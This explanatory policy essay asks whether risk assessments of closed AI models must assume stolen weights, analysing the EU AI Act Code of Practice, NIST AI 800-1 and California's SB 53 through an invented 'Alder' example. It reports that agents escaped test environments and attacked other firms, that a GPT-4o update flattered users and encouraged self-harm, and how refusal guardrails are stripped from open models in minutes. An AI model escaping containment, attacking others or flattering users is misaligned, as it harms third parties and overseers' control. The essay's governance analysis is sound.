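# Whether risk assessments of closed AI models must assume the weights could be stolen

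## Model weights, safeguards and what a thief would get

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of billions of numbers, called its weights or parameters. The program that runs it is fairly short. The developer's computers adjust the weights little by little during training, and the resulting values make one model better than another at chemistry or at writing code. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSU, compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. When someone types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, combines those with the weights over many steps, and produces the answer piece by piece. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further by adjusting the weights again.

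Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. With a closed model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host, and users send their requests there. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a scale of access in the *International AI Safety Report*. It starts with models that no outsider can use, followed by chat applications, interfaces that let other companies' software send requests, and interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model (train it a little more on their own examples) without holding its weights. People usually call all of these closed. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

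Developers of the most capable models now assess the risk of serious harm before release, partly because laws have begun to require it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the regimes its compliance framework covers. For a closed model, such an assessment relies heavily on safeguards, the measures that keep people from using the model to do harm. Most safeguards work only while the developer has the sole copy of the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but an assessor still has to decide whether to allow for one.

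### Where the safeguards sit

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, or "baked into the model parameters", as Bengio and colleagues put it. A familiar example is refusal, which the developer teaches after the main training run by training the model further on demonstrations and human ratings until it declines, say, to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal behavior is stored in the same numbers as the model's other abilities, so there is no separate list of banned topics that someone could find and delete. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

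Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, around the model. Filters check each request and answer and block some of them, and monitoring looks for customers whose requests are worrying when taken together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a variant of this. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the service passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The rerouting happens outside Fable 5, which could still answer these requests itself.

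Developers also check who gets an account and limit what that account can do. Anthropic's System Card, released in September 2026, describes two products that rely on these controls. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights", so everything that separates them lies outside the weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and it relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted.

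Control of the servers also lets a developer withdraw an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

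### What happens to each after a theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the filters, monitoring and account checks that the developer applies to its customers. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who holds an open-weight model can trivially disable the filters that come with it. A thief would need to do this only if he had stolen the filters too. The developer's bans, patches and withdrawals would not affect the stolen copy either. Anyone who stole the weights behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1.

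A thief who steals the weights gets a model that still refuses some requests, so the value of those refusals as a safeguard depends on how hard they are to remove. In published models, they can be removed very quickly. In a *Financial Times* report of May 2026, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), journalists used a publicly available tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model responded on subjects that the original refused to discuss. The *Financial Times* also worked with Alice, an AI security company, on tests in which modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

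Alice stands to gain from such findings because it sells guardrails and adversarial testing. It raised $140 million in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). But the newspaper did the ten-minute removal itself, and Google did not dispute the general point, calling the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models that users had altered with this family of techniques by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, WYSU reported.

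Safeguards could also be removed cheaply before the current tools existed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) briefly surveys the research, including an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. In another, researchers stripped protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning interface, so keeping the weights private is not a complete defence. However, a developer can close that interface but cannot shut down a stolen copy of the model.

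A stolen frontier model would be harder to run and modify than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024 and is small compared with the models that worry governments. A thief would need much more hardware and probably some skilled people. The *Financial Times* article notes that the technique does not easily work on closed systems because outsiders cannot access their internals. Theft would remove that obstacle. Developers do not seem to count on refusals surviving. Google DeepMind (2025), explaining why it had added security recommendations to its safety framework, wrote that "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards".

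Filtering training data may protect a stolen model better than safeguards added after training. A thief can suppress a model's refusals with little effort because the model still has the underlying knowledge. If the model never learned the material, the thief has to teach it, which takes data and expertise. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training. Casper and colleagues report more mixed results. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science, but it does little for simple tendencies such as refusing, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, filtering only makes a stolen model harder and slower to misuse, which may still help a good deal against a thief with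 modest means.

A stolen model could be more dangerous than a published one in one respect. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, but "potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer that plans to publish the weights can filter the training data with publication in mind, test what happens when people tamper with the model, and release it in stages. A developer that expects to keep the weights private has less reason to take these steps. Its servers may also hold versions with no safeguards to remove. Anthropic's System Card mentions a "helpful-only" version of this kind that exists during training.

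### Three demands a rule could make

A rule-maker who takes this seriously has several ways of putting it into a risk assessment, and people often run them together.

A rule can require the developer to measure what a model can do **without safeguards**. This requirement doesn't have to assume that the weights could be stolen, because there are other reasons to want the test. For instance, users sometimes persuade a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

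A rule can require the developer to include a **theft scenario**, which means estimating how likely the weights are to be stolen and how much harm would follow, then counting the result along with the other risks.

A rule can instead require a **theft assumption**, meaning the developer must assess the model as if its weights had already been stolen and its safeguards disabled.

An invented model makes the difference visible. Call it Alder, and let it be closed. Testers who run it with few or no safeguards find that it could help a person with basic laboratory training to make a known pathogen. With the filters and account checks working, the developer puts the chance that someone uses the hosted service for a mass-casualty attack within a year at 1 in 100,000. If thieves had the weights, it thinks, the chance of an attack by that route would be 1 in 1,000. It puts the chance of a theft at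 2%, and it has promised to release nothing that carries a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000. All four figures are made up, and a real developer would have trouble defending any of them. But they allow a small sum:

$$R = h + p \cdot s$$

Here $R$ is the total risk, $h$ is the risk through the hosted service, $p$ is the chance that the weights are stolen, and $s$ is the risk once thieves have them. The three demands differ in how they treat $p$.

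Under a rule that requires only the test, the developer runs it, records the alarming result, and may then argue that the public will only use Alder with its safeguards in place. That amounts to setting $p$ at zero. The total is then 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, and the developer releases Alder.

If the assessment includes a theft scenario, the developer has to state its 2% estimate of the chance of theft. Theft then adds 2 in 100,000 to the risk, for a total of 3 in 100,000. Alder is still released, but the decision now depends on the 2%, which others can ask the developer to justify. With the other figures fixed, Alder passes as long as the chance of theft is no more than 9%.

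If the assessment assumes the weights will be stolen, $p$ is 1 and the total is 101 in 100,000. That is ten times the limit, so the developer keeps Alder in-house. The table shows the results for stronger and weaker protection of the weights.

| Chance of theft in a year | Test only | Theft scenario | Theft assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 100,000: release | 1.2 in 100,000: release | 101 in 100,000: hold back |
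| 2% | 1 in 100,000: release | 3 in 100,000: release | 101 in 100,000: hold back |
| 20% | 1 in 100,000: release | 21 in 100,000: hold back | 101 in 100,000: hold back |

Only the theft scenario gives different results for careful and careless developers. A rule that stops at the test lets developers take credit for weight protection, the measures meant to keep the weights from being copied, even if that protection is poor. A developer with a 20% chance of theft passes as easily as one with a 0.2% chance. The theft assumption gives no credit for protection, so a developer could spend heavily to cut its chance of theft a hundredfold and the assessment would not change.

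As a matter of incentives, that is a strong objection to the theft assumption. The case for the assumption is that $p$ may be close to unknowable. There is no public record of thefts to count, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. If a developer estimates 2% when the truth is 20%, including the scenario in the assessment protects nobody, and a stolen copy cannot be recalled once the error is discovered. People who accept this argument would rather hold every closed model to the standard of an open one. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who publish weights have to consider the whole range of altered versions that others might make, and cannot count on any safeguard outside the weights. The theft assumption applies the same requirements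 to developers who never meant to publish.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines these demands. The company first assesses inherent risk, meaning what a model might contribute to without mitigations, and then the residual risk with mitigations in place. It defines misuse to include harm from "deployed or exfiltrated models" (exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control). When a model reaches one of the framework's dangerous-capability thresholds for misuse, Google can still accept the risk if its safeguards reduce the danger in deployment enough and its weight protection reaches a recommended level or is otherwise adequate. Weight security therefore counts in the assessment, as it does in Alder's theft scenario, but Google uses a level of protection, whereas Alder's developer used a percentage.

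Requiring assessments to assume theft would matter a good deal for models already on sale. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, and it offers the same weights to the public as Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards around them. If Anthropic had to assume theft, its assessment would count that ability but not the safeguards. Unless it chose not to build such a model, its main option would be to remove the ability from the weights, by filtering the training data or a similar method. The vetted life scientists would then probably lose part of what they use the model for.

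## What the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice require

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties for AI models fall on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Article 55(1) requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

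Article 55(1) does not mention stolen weights. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. Recital 115 lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers that a developer's cybersecurity should address, while recital 114 is about managing risk throughout a model's life. The Act therefore connects theft with the duty to protect a model, but it is less clear on whether the risk assessment should also cover theft.

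The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes into much more detail. Its drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, were independent experts chosen by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers. The Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code, for short), published on 10 July 2025, turns Article 55(1) into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs (a signatory) can use the EU Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the drafters warn that keeping to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

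According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies can sign the chapters separately. In July 2025 xAI announced it would sign only the safety chapter, and Meta announced it would sign none.

### What the AI Office has asked for so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models to evaluate them, and impose fines, according to AI Office director Lucilla Sioli in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A developer with deficient security precautions could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.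 Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that looks too late, since Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received a separate set of questions about safety and security.

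Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a Euractiv report, says the Commission wants evidence of the measures that keep people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked about physical safeguards, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. As reported, the security questions concern how well developers protect the weights and do not cover what a developer should assume in its risk assessment if that protection fails.

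It is unclear how binding the letters are. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model developers as binding, but says that recipients need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model. A misleading answer to a simple request can still lead to a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered.

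ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other firms. In the most prominent case, in July, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Virkkunen admitted learning of some incidents from the press, according to ECO. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Some outlets had described the Commission's questioning as an investigation as early as October, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible.

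Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The concern applies strongly to weight protection because outsiders can probe a hosted model for weaknesses, but only the developer and the reviewers it admits can see how well it protects its servers.

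The July attack also raised a dispute, relevant to theft, over whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official had in mind a model that broke out, but the same argument would seem to cover a model stolen before release. Signatories to the Code have less room to make the lawyers' argument, because they promise to protect a model "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release.

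### Where theft comes into the assessment

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards or better weight protection and repeats the steps. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

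Samwald and colleagues write that "the model" in a risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and the corresponding versions with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". For Alder, the invented closed model that could help someone make a known pathogen, this covers more than the hosted product with its filters on. If Alder's developer has a helpful-only version, that version is part of Alder, and the developer can't leave it out on the grounds that no customer will ever use it. The EU Code accordingly provides for evaluators to have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, so it does contain a test without safeguards.

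Signatories consider theft when they identify risks. Appendix 1.3.3 lists potential sources of systemic risk, including "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and "vulnerability to model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)". It also lists poor infrastructure security, the developer's release strategy, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model. An assessor has to consider all of these but may conclude that one of them adds little risk in a particular case.

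A developer must describe, for every risk, the pathways by which the harm could come about, and a list of the ways Alder might contribute to a biological attack would be incomplete without theft. This holds even though the developer doesn't have to study exfiltration to classify biological weapons as a systemic risk. Under Measure 2.1, signatories analyse sources to decide which risks count as systemic beyond the four compulsory ones, and biological weapons are already compulsory.

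Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and lets the signatory decide how many to include and how detailed to make them. It does not name theft or any other scenario. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. By that standard, Alder's developer needs a theft scenario, because by its own figures Alder is a hundred times more dangerous if stolen than behind its filters. A developer whose model has no significant dangerous abilities could reasonably leave one out.

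The signatory then estimates "the probability and severity of harm" under Measure 3.4, in numbers or in words. One of the drafters' examples is a table entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Alder's developer could therefore meet this measure without writing down its 2% chance of theft. It would produce one entry for biological weapons that combines misuse of the hosted service with misuse of a stolen copy. On the invented figures, theft contributes twice as much risk as the hosted service, but the AI Office could not tell that from the word "unlikely".

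Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Their risk estimates must reflect what they know about serious incidents, so a developer whose weights have already been stolen would have trouble defending an estimate made before the theft.

### How much credit safeguards and secrecy earn

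Signatories use tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, to help decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must then add a safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for uncertainty about whether safeguards and weight protection will work, for example because of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This provision is the most directly relevant to theft, because a stolen copy can be run without the filters and account checks.

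The size of the margin can decide whether a model passes. Alder's total, with theft included, was 3 in 100,000 against a limit of 10. If its developer allows for error by multiplying the chance of theft by four, the total rises to 9 and Alder passes, but multiplying by five raises it to 11 and Alder fails. The EU Code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a number. The developer has to explain its margin in the Model Report, the document in which a signatory argues to the AI Office that a model's risks are acceptable.

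The provision on safeguards, Measure 5.1, is more favourable to closed models. It requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can argue that its customers cannot fine-tune the refusals away, or can do so only through an interface it controls. Samwald and colleagues go further and give "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safeguard. Keeping the weights private therefore counts in the developer's favour, apart from any protection it gives against theft.

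Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models well enough that the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. Each signatory must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protection is meant to stop. Whether these risks are acceptable is part of the same decision on acceptable risk that governs the rest of the Code. A developer must therefore judge the risk of theft, and it may take its protection into account.

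In the Model Report, the developer must then state how much that protection reduces risk. Measure 7.3 requires it to compare the systemic risks with safeguards and weight protection in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, by prompting, tools or further training, and a competent thief would do much the same. Alder's report would give the risk with protection in place as 3 in 100,000. The natural figure to compare it with is 1 in 1,000, the risk once thieves have the weights.

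Other figures are possible because the measure doesn't specify who has the fully elicited model. If Alder's developer assumes the model is running on its own service, with the filters off but account checks and bans still working, its figure could be much lower. To make the comparison informative, an assessor should state which case the second figure describes. In either case, Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report the gap but doesn't require it to hold Alder back because the gap is large.

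Measure 7.2 attracts less notice but may be more useful for addressing theft. It requires the developer to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". If the justification for Alder depends on nobody else having the weights, their theft is one of those conditions and belongs in the report. If the weights are stolen, the developer must update the report, but the AI Office will already know how much depended on keeping them secure.

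### A stricter and a looser reading

Together, these provisions suggest that the EU Code requires testing without safeguards and some consideration of theft, but does not require risk assessments to assume theft. The text also supports stricter and looser readings.

The case for assuming theft starts with the glossary, which defines the model to include versions without safeguards or security. The risks "stemming from the model" have to be acceptable, so one could argue that they must be acceptable even for a version with no security, which anybody could take. The tiers support the same assumption, since a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability keeps that ability when the developer adds a filter. Samwald and colleagues also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and data on thefts of frontier models are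 very poor.

This reading conflicts with how the assessment works. When a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it is supposed to add safeguards "and/or" security and then assess the risk again. If the second assessment had to ignore both, it would give the same result as the first unless the signatory altered the model itself. Commitment 6 would also make little sense, because its purpose is to make the risk of theft acceptable through protection, which is impossible if the assessor must assume that the protection has failed. Even without this reading, the glossary ensures that the developer tests the dangerous versions and counts them according to the chance that somebody obtains them.

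A developer who prefers the looser reading would begin with the word "appropriate", which qualifies the scenarios, the safeguards and the margin. No measure lists theft as a compulsory scenario, and the listed sources are only potential ones. Safeguards have to suit the release strategy, and theft is not part of that strategy. The developer could then say that it deals with theft separately. Because its protection meets its Security Goal, the risk estimate need only cover people who use the hosted service. In Alder's sum, this sets the chance of theft at zero.

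The developer would be right that weight protection can largely handle theft, but its case for treating the risk as zero is weak. A Security Goal specifies which attackers the protection is meant to stop, so it leaves out stronger ones, and the protection may fail even against those it covers. Measure 4.1 rules out treating protection as perfect, because the safety margin has to allow for people getting around security. The release strategy doesn't help the developer much either, because it appears in the measure on whether safeguards are robust, while theft comes under a different commitment with its own test of acceptable risk.

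A middle reading is that developers must include theft with a probability above zero, but may make that probability small if they can justify it. This is effectively a theft scenario, even if it isn't called one. The EU Code is vague about how explicit the scenario has to be. A signatory that mentions theft with a single word in a risk table would probably meet Measure 3.4, but would find it harder to justify its margin. AI Office guidance could change this, because signatories must interpret the Code in accordance with it. The Code also asks for an interpretation that serves the purpose of reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading in a close case.

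### What changed after the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the last public draft, was firmer on weight protection than the final text. It would have committed signatories to at least "the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". RAND, an American research organisation, grades weight protection from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it should withstand. The draft required protection against well-resourced non-state attackers and against insiders, whether people or AI systems, with higher security levels to follow.

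In the final text, each signatory defines its own Security Goal. The drafters kept non-state attackers and insiders as a minimum and defined the former in the glossary, but they dropped the RAND level as a requirement. RAND's report now appears only as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its measures with in the Model Report. This makes the risk assessment more important. If the RAND level had remained a requirement, the AI Office could have assumed a certain level of protection when reading a developer's estimate of theft. Now it has to look at which attackers the developer chose, and why.

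The change to the safety margin went the other way. In the draft, the margin was supposed to reflect "general uncertainty in systemic risk assessment and mitigation results". The final text specifically mentions security as well as safeguards, and gives circumvention and deactivation as examples. Under the final text, evaluation teams should also get access, as appropriate, to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, much as the draft provided for "access to the model without safeguards".

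The draft also covered a risk that testing creates. Evaluators may train a model further or remove its refusals to find out what it can do, and the modified version would be more dangerous than the original if stolen. The draft would have required signatories to match such work with "appropriate, potentially increased, security measures". The final text has a shorter instruction to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and to protect the evaluations accordingly.

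### Models that pass as "similarly safe or safer"

Signatories can do less of this work for a model that closely resembles one they have already assessed. Appendix 2 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. The developer can then skip independent evaluation of that risk and, after release, need not give researchers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the new model has this status for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the Model Report.

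The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no known difference in its characteristics that could materially increase the risk. The drafters' examples of characteristics are architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (roughly, the model's tools and access) and "safety mitigations", but not security.

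Suppose Alder's developer builds Alder 2, with the same scores and filters, and runs it in a rented data centre where the chance of theft is 20% instead of 2%. Alder 2 would pass if judged only by the drafters' examples, but its total risk would be seven times Alder's and more than twice the developer's own limit. The benchmark condition would not catch this increase, because benchmarks measure what a model can do, regardless of how well the developer guards the weights.

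Two other parts of the appendix should catch this. The developer must have "no other reasonable grounds" to believe that the risk is materially higher, and a tenfold rise in the chance of theft is clearly such a ground. One could also argue that theft from a poorly guarded site is a materially different scenario. So Alder 2 should not qualify, and a developer that knew about the weaker protection could not honestly claim the status. But nothing in the conditions directs the developer to compare security, so it has to think of this itself, and it makes the judgment before any outside review.

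The reference model may also be a weak point. A model on the market before the EU Code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided the developer has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The information the appendix requires again includes safety mitigations but not security. A developer could therefore compare Alder 2 with a model whose weight protection it never assessed under these rules.

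Commitment 6 still applies to a model with this status. Alder 2 would need protection that meets the Security Goal, and the Model Report would have to describe that protection and justify the claim of similarity. The AI Office could reject the claim after reading the report. But a signatory may submit the report on the day it puts the model on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days after an interim version, so Alder 2 could be on sale and running in the rented data centre before an official had checked the claim.

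## What American and British law and guidance require

The most detailed US instructions on accounting for theft in a risk assessment are in a nonbinding document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST drafted it in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Three states have since passed laws that bind the largest developers, but those laws address theft only briefly. A bill in Congress would give officials and outside reviewers a bigger role. Britain has only voluntary guidance.

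### NIST's first draft

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024) is for developers of large general models that could help people cause serious harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. The third of its seven objectives is to manage the risk of model theft. NIST advises a company to "develop a model that relies on confidentiality" only once it has sufficiently reduced that risk. A model relies on confidentiality if, like the invented closed model Alder, it would be too dangerous if others had its weights.

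The word "develop" matters because NIST wants the developer to settle the question of theft before it builds the model, whereas signatories of the EU Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The earlier deadline makes sense because the weights are on the developer's servers from the start of training, and a copy stolen a month before release is as useful as one stolen a month after.

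A developer can't test a model before training it, so NIST's guidance calls for a forecast. The developer lists threat profiles, each combining a dangerous ability, a type of person who might use it and the harmful task that person might accomplish. It estimates the planned model's abilities by comparing the model with existing ones, and it sets a limit on acceptable risk for each profile.

The developer then assesses how likely each type of attacker is to steal the model, given their resources, motives and skill. NIST suggests considering how well the developer follows good cybersecurity practice, what an insider could do alone or with an outside attacker, and how hard it is for hired specialists to break in. Finally, the developer combines the model's forecast abilities with the probability of theft and compares the result with its risk limit. If the risk is too high, it should change its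 plans or stop until the risk is under control. It should repeat the assessment from time to time, and before any decision that might make the model much more capable.

Alder's developer could do this calculation before training. If the chance of theft were 2%, Alder would be within the limit and training could begin. If it were 20%, the developer would have to improve its security or abandon Alder before it had any customers.

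This is a more explicit theft scenario than the EU Code contains, because the developer has to estimate the probability of theft as a separate input. It doesn't require the developer to assume that theft will happen, since better protection lowers the result. But NIST lets the developer choose the limit, and it lists evidence about theft without giving a method for turning that evidence into a probability. A company that wanted to build Alder could choose a generous limit and an optimistic 2% probability of theft.

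In the first draft, NIST also recommends that developers test what a thief could achieve with the weights and the ability to connect the model to other tools. If a real attacker might put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the difference. Red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should consider each level of access an attacker might have, from the public interface to the weights, and find the lowest level at which an attack succeeds.

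That last exercise shows whether the model's safety depends on keeping its weights secret. If the red team fails to get Alder's help through the hosted service but succeeds easily with the weights, safety depends mostly on secrecy, and the assessment has to consider how well the developer protects the weights. If the team also succeeds through the hosted service, theft matters less, because the developer already has a serious problem with its filters.

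### What NIST changed in January 2025

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) changed its third objective to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". Unauthorised access is broader than theft in that it includes an intruder who gets into the system and uses the model without copying it. It doesn't include jailbreaking by ordinary customers, which NIST classes as unauthorised use. The words "if necessary" make the objective more conditional. NIST explains that some models pose enough risk to need careful storage, which implies that others don't.

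The first draft had a separate practice of comparing the risk from theft with the company's limit before development. NIST removed that practice, along with the explicit instruction to combine abilities with the probability of theft. It kept the main advice in a list of security recommendations, which is that a company should develop a model that relies on confidentiality only if the risk of unauthorised access is low enough. NIST also added that a company that learns of an increased risk of unauthorised access should adjust or halt development until it has dealt with that risk.

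Theft can still enter the risk assessment. Developers estimate the likelihood and impact of harm for every threat profile and assess whether unauthorised access would significantly increase the risk. An appendix on chemical and biological weapons lists "potential for model weight exfiltration" among the abilities that distinguish types of attacker. A lone amateur would score low on this and a well-funded group higher, so Alder's developer might count theft in the group's profile but not in the amateur's.

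NIST's second draft gives clearer advice on testing safeguards but drops the recommendation to assess what an actor with the weights could do. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and as part of a finished product, and tells evaluators to get the best performance they can, including by fine-tuning. In practice the tests would be much the same. The change affects how a developer uses the results, because a test without safeguards doesn't by itself direct anyone to consider how an attacker might obtain such a model.

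NIST adds that cloud companies can help to protect weights and should agree with developers on protection that matches the risk, which would apply to a developer that trains or runs its model in a rented data centre. NIST also says it may be appropriate to delay development if the available safeguards aren't sufficient, "including considering the risk of unauthorized access". The second draft measures risk against what attackers could already do with other tools, which raises the question of how to account for openly available models.

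A developer that followed either draft in good faith would probably reach the same decision about Alder. The second draft makes it easier to avoid the subject, because a developer can conclude that its model doesn't need careful storage and skip the estimate.

### The comments and the missing final version

Many comments on the first draft were about how widely it should apply. In *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, Chan and Anderljung called the draft a commendable first step but wanted NIST to specify what counts as a dual-use foundation model. They work at GovAI, a research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity. The definition matters for theft because a company cannot reasonably guard every model as if it were Alder.

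SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, wanted NIST to recognise the limits of current methods for measuring misuse risk, and to label practices as "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. Estimating the probability of theft could reasonably carry that label. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. Its members would have reason to like "if necessary", since weight theft isn't a concern for developers that publish their weights. But the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines, so the revision wasn't simply a concession to industry.

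NIST does not seem to have finished AI 800-1. Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order that gave NIST the task. Comments on the draft closed on 15 March 2025 (NIST, 2025). TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI guidance, still listed it as a draft in September 2025. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes it as an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

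The state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks. A finished NIST guideline would have been an obvious one to include. Developers can still cite the draft, and assessors will find few better step-by-step procedures for assessing theft, but it would be hard to accuse a company that ignores it of ignoring a national standard, because NIST never issued it as one.

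### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists what the framework has to cover. Several items are about risk assessment: the developer's mitigation measures, how it reviews assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model, and how it manages risk from using its models internally. Theft comes under a separate item, the cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Nothing in the list connects the two, so a developer could describe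 its protection of the weights in one chapter and its risk assessment in another, without saying in the assessment what happens if that protection fails.

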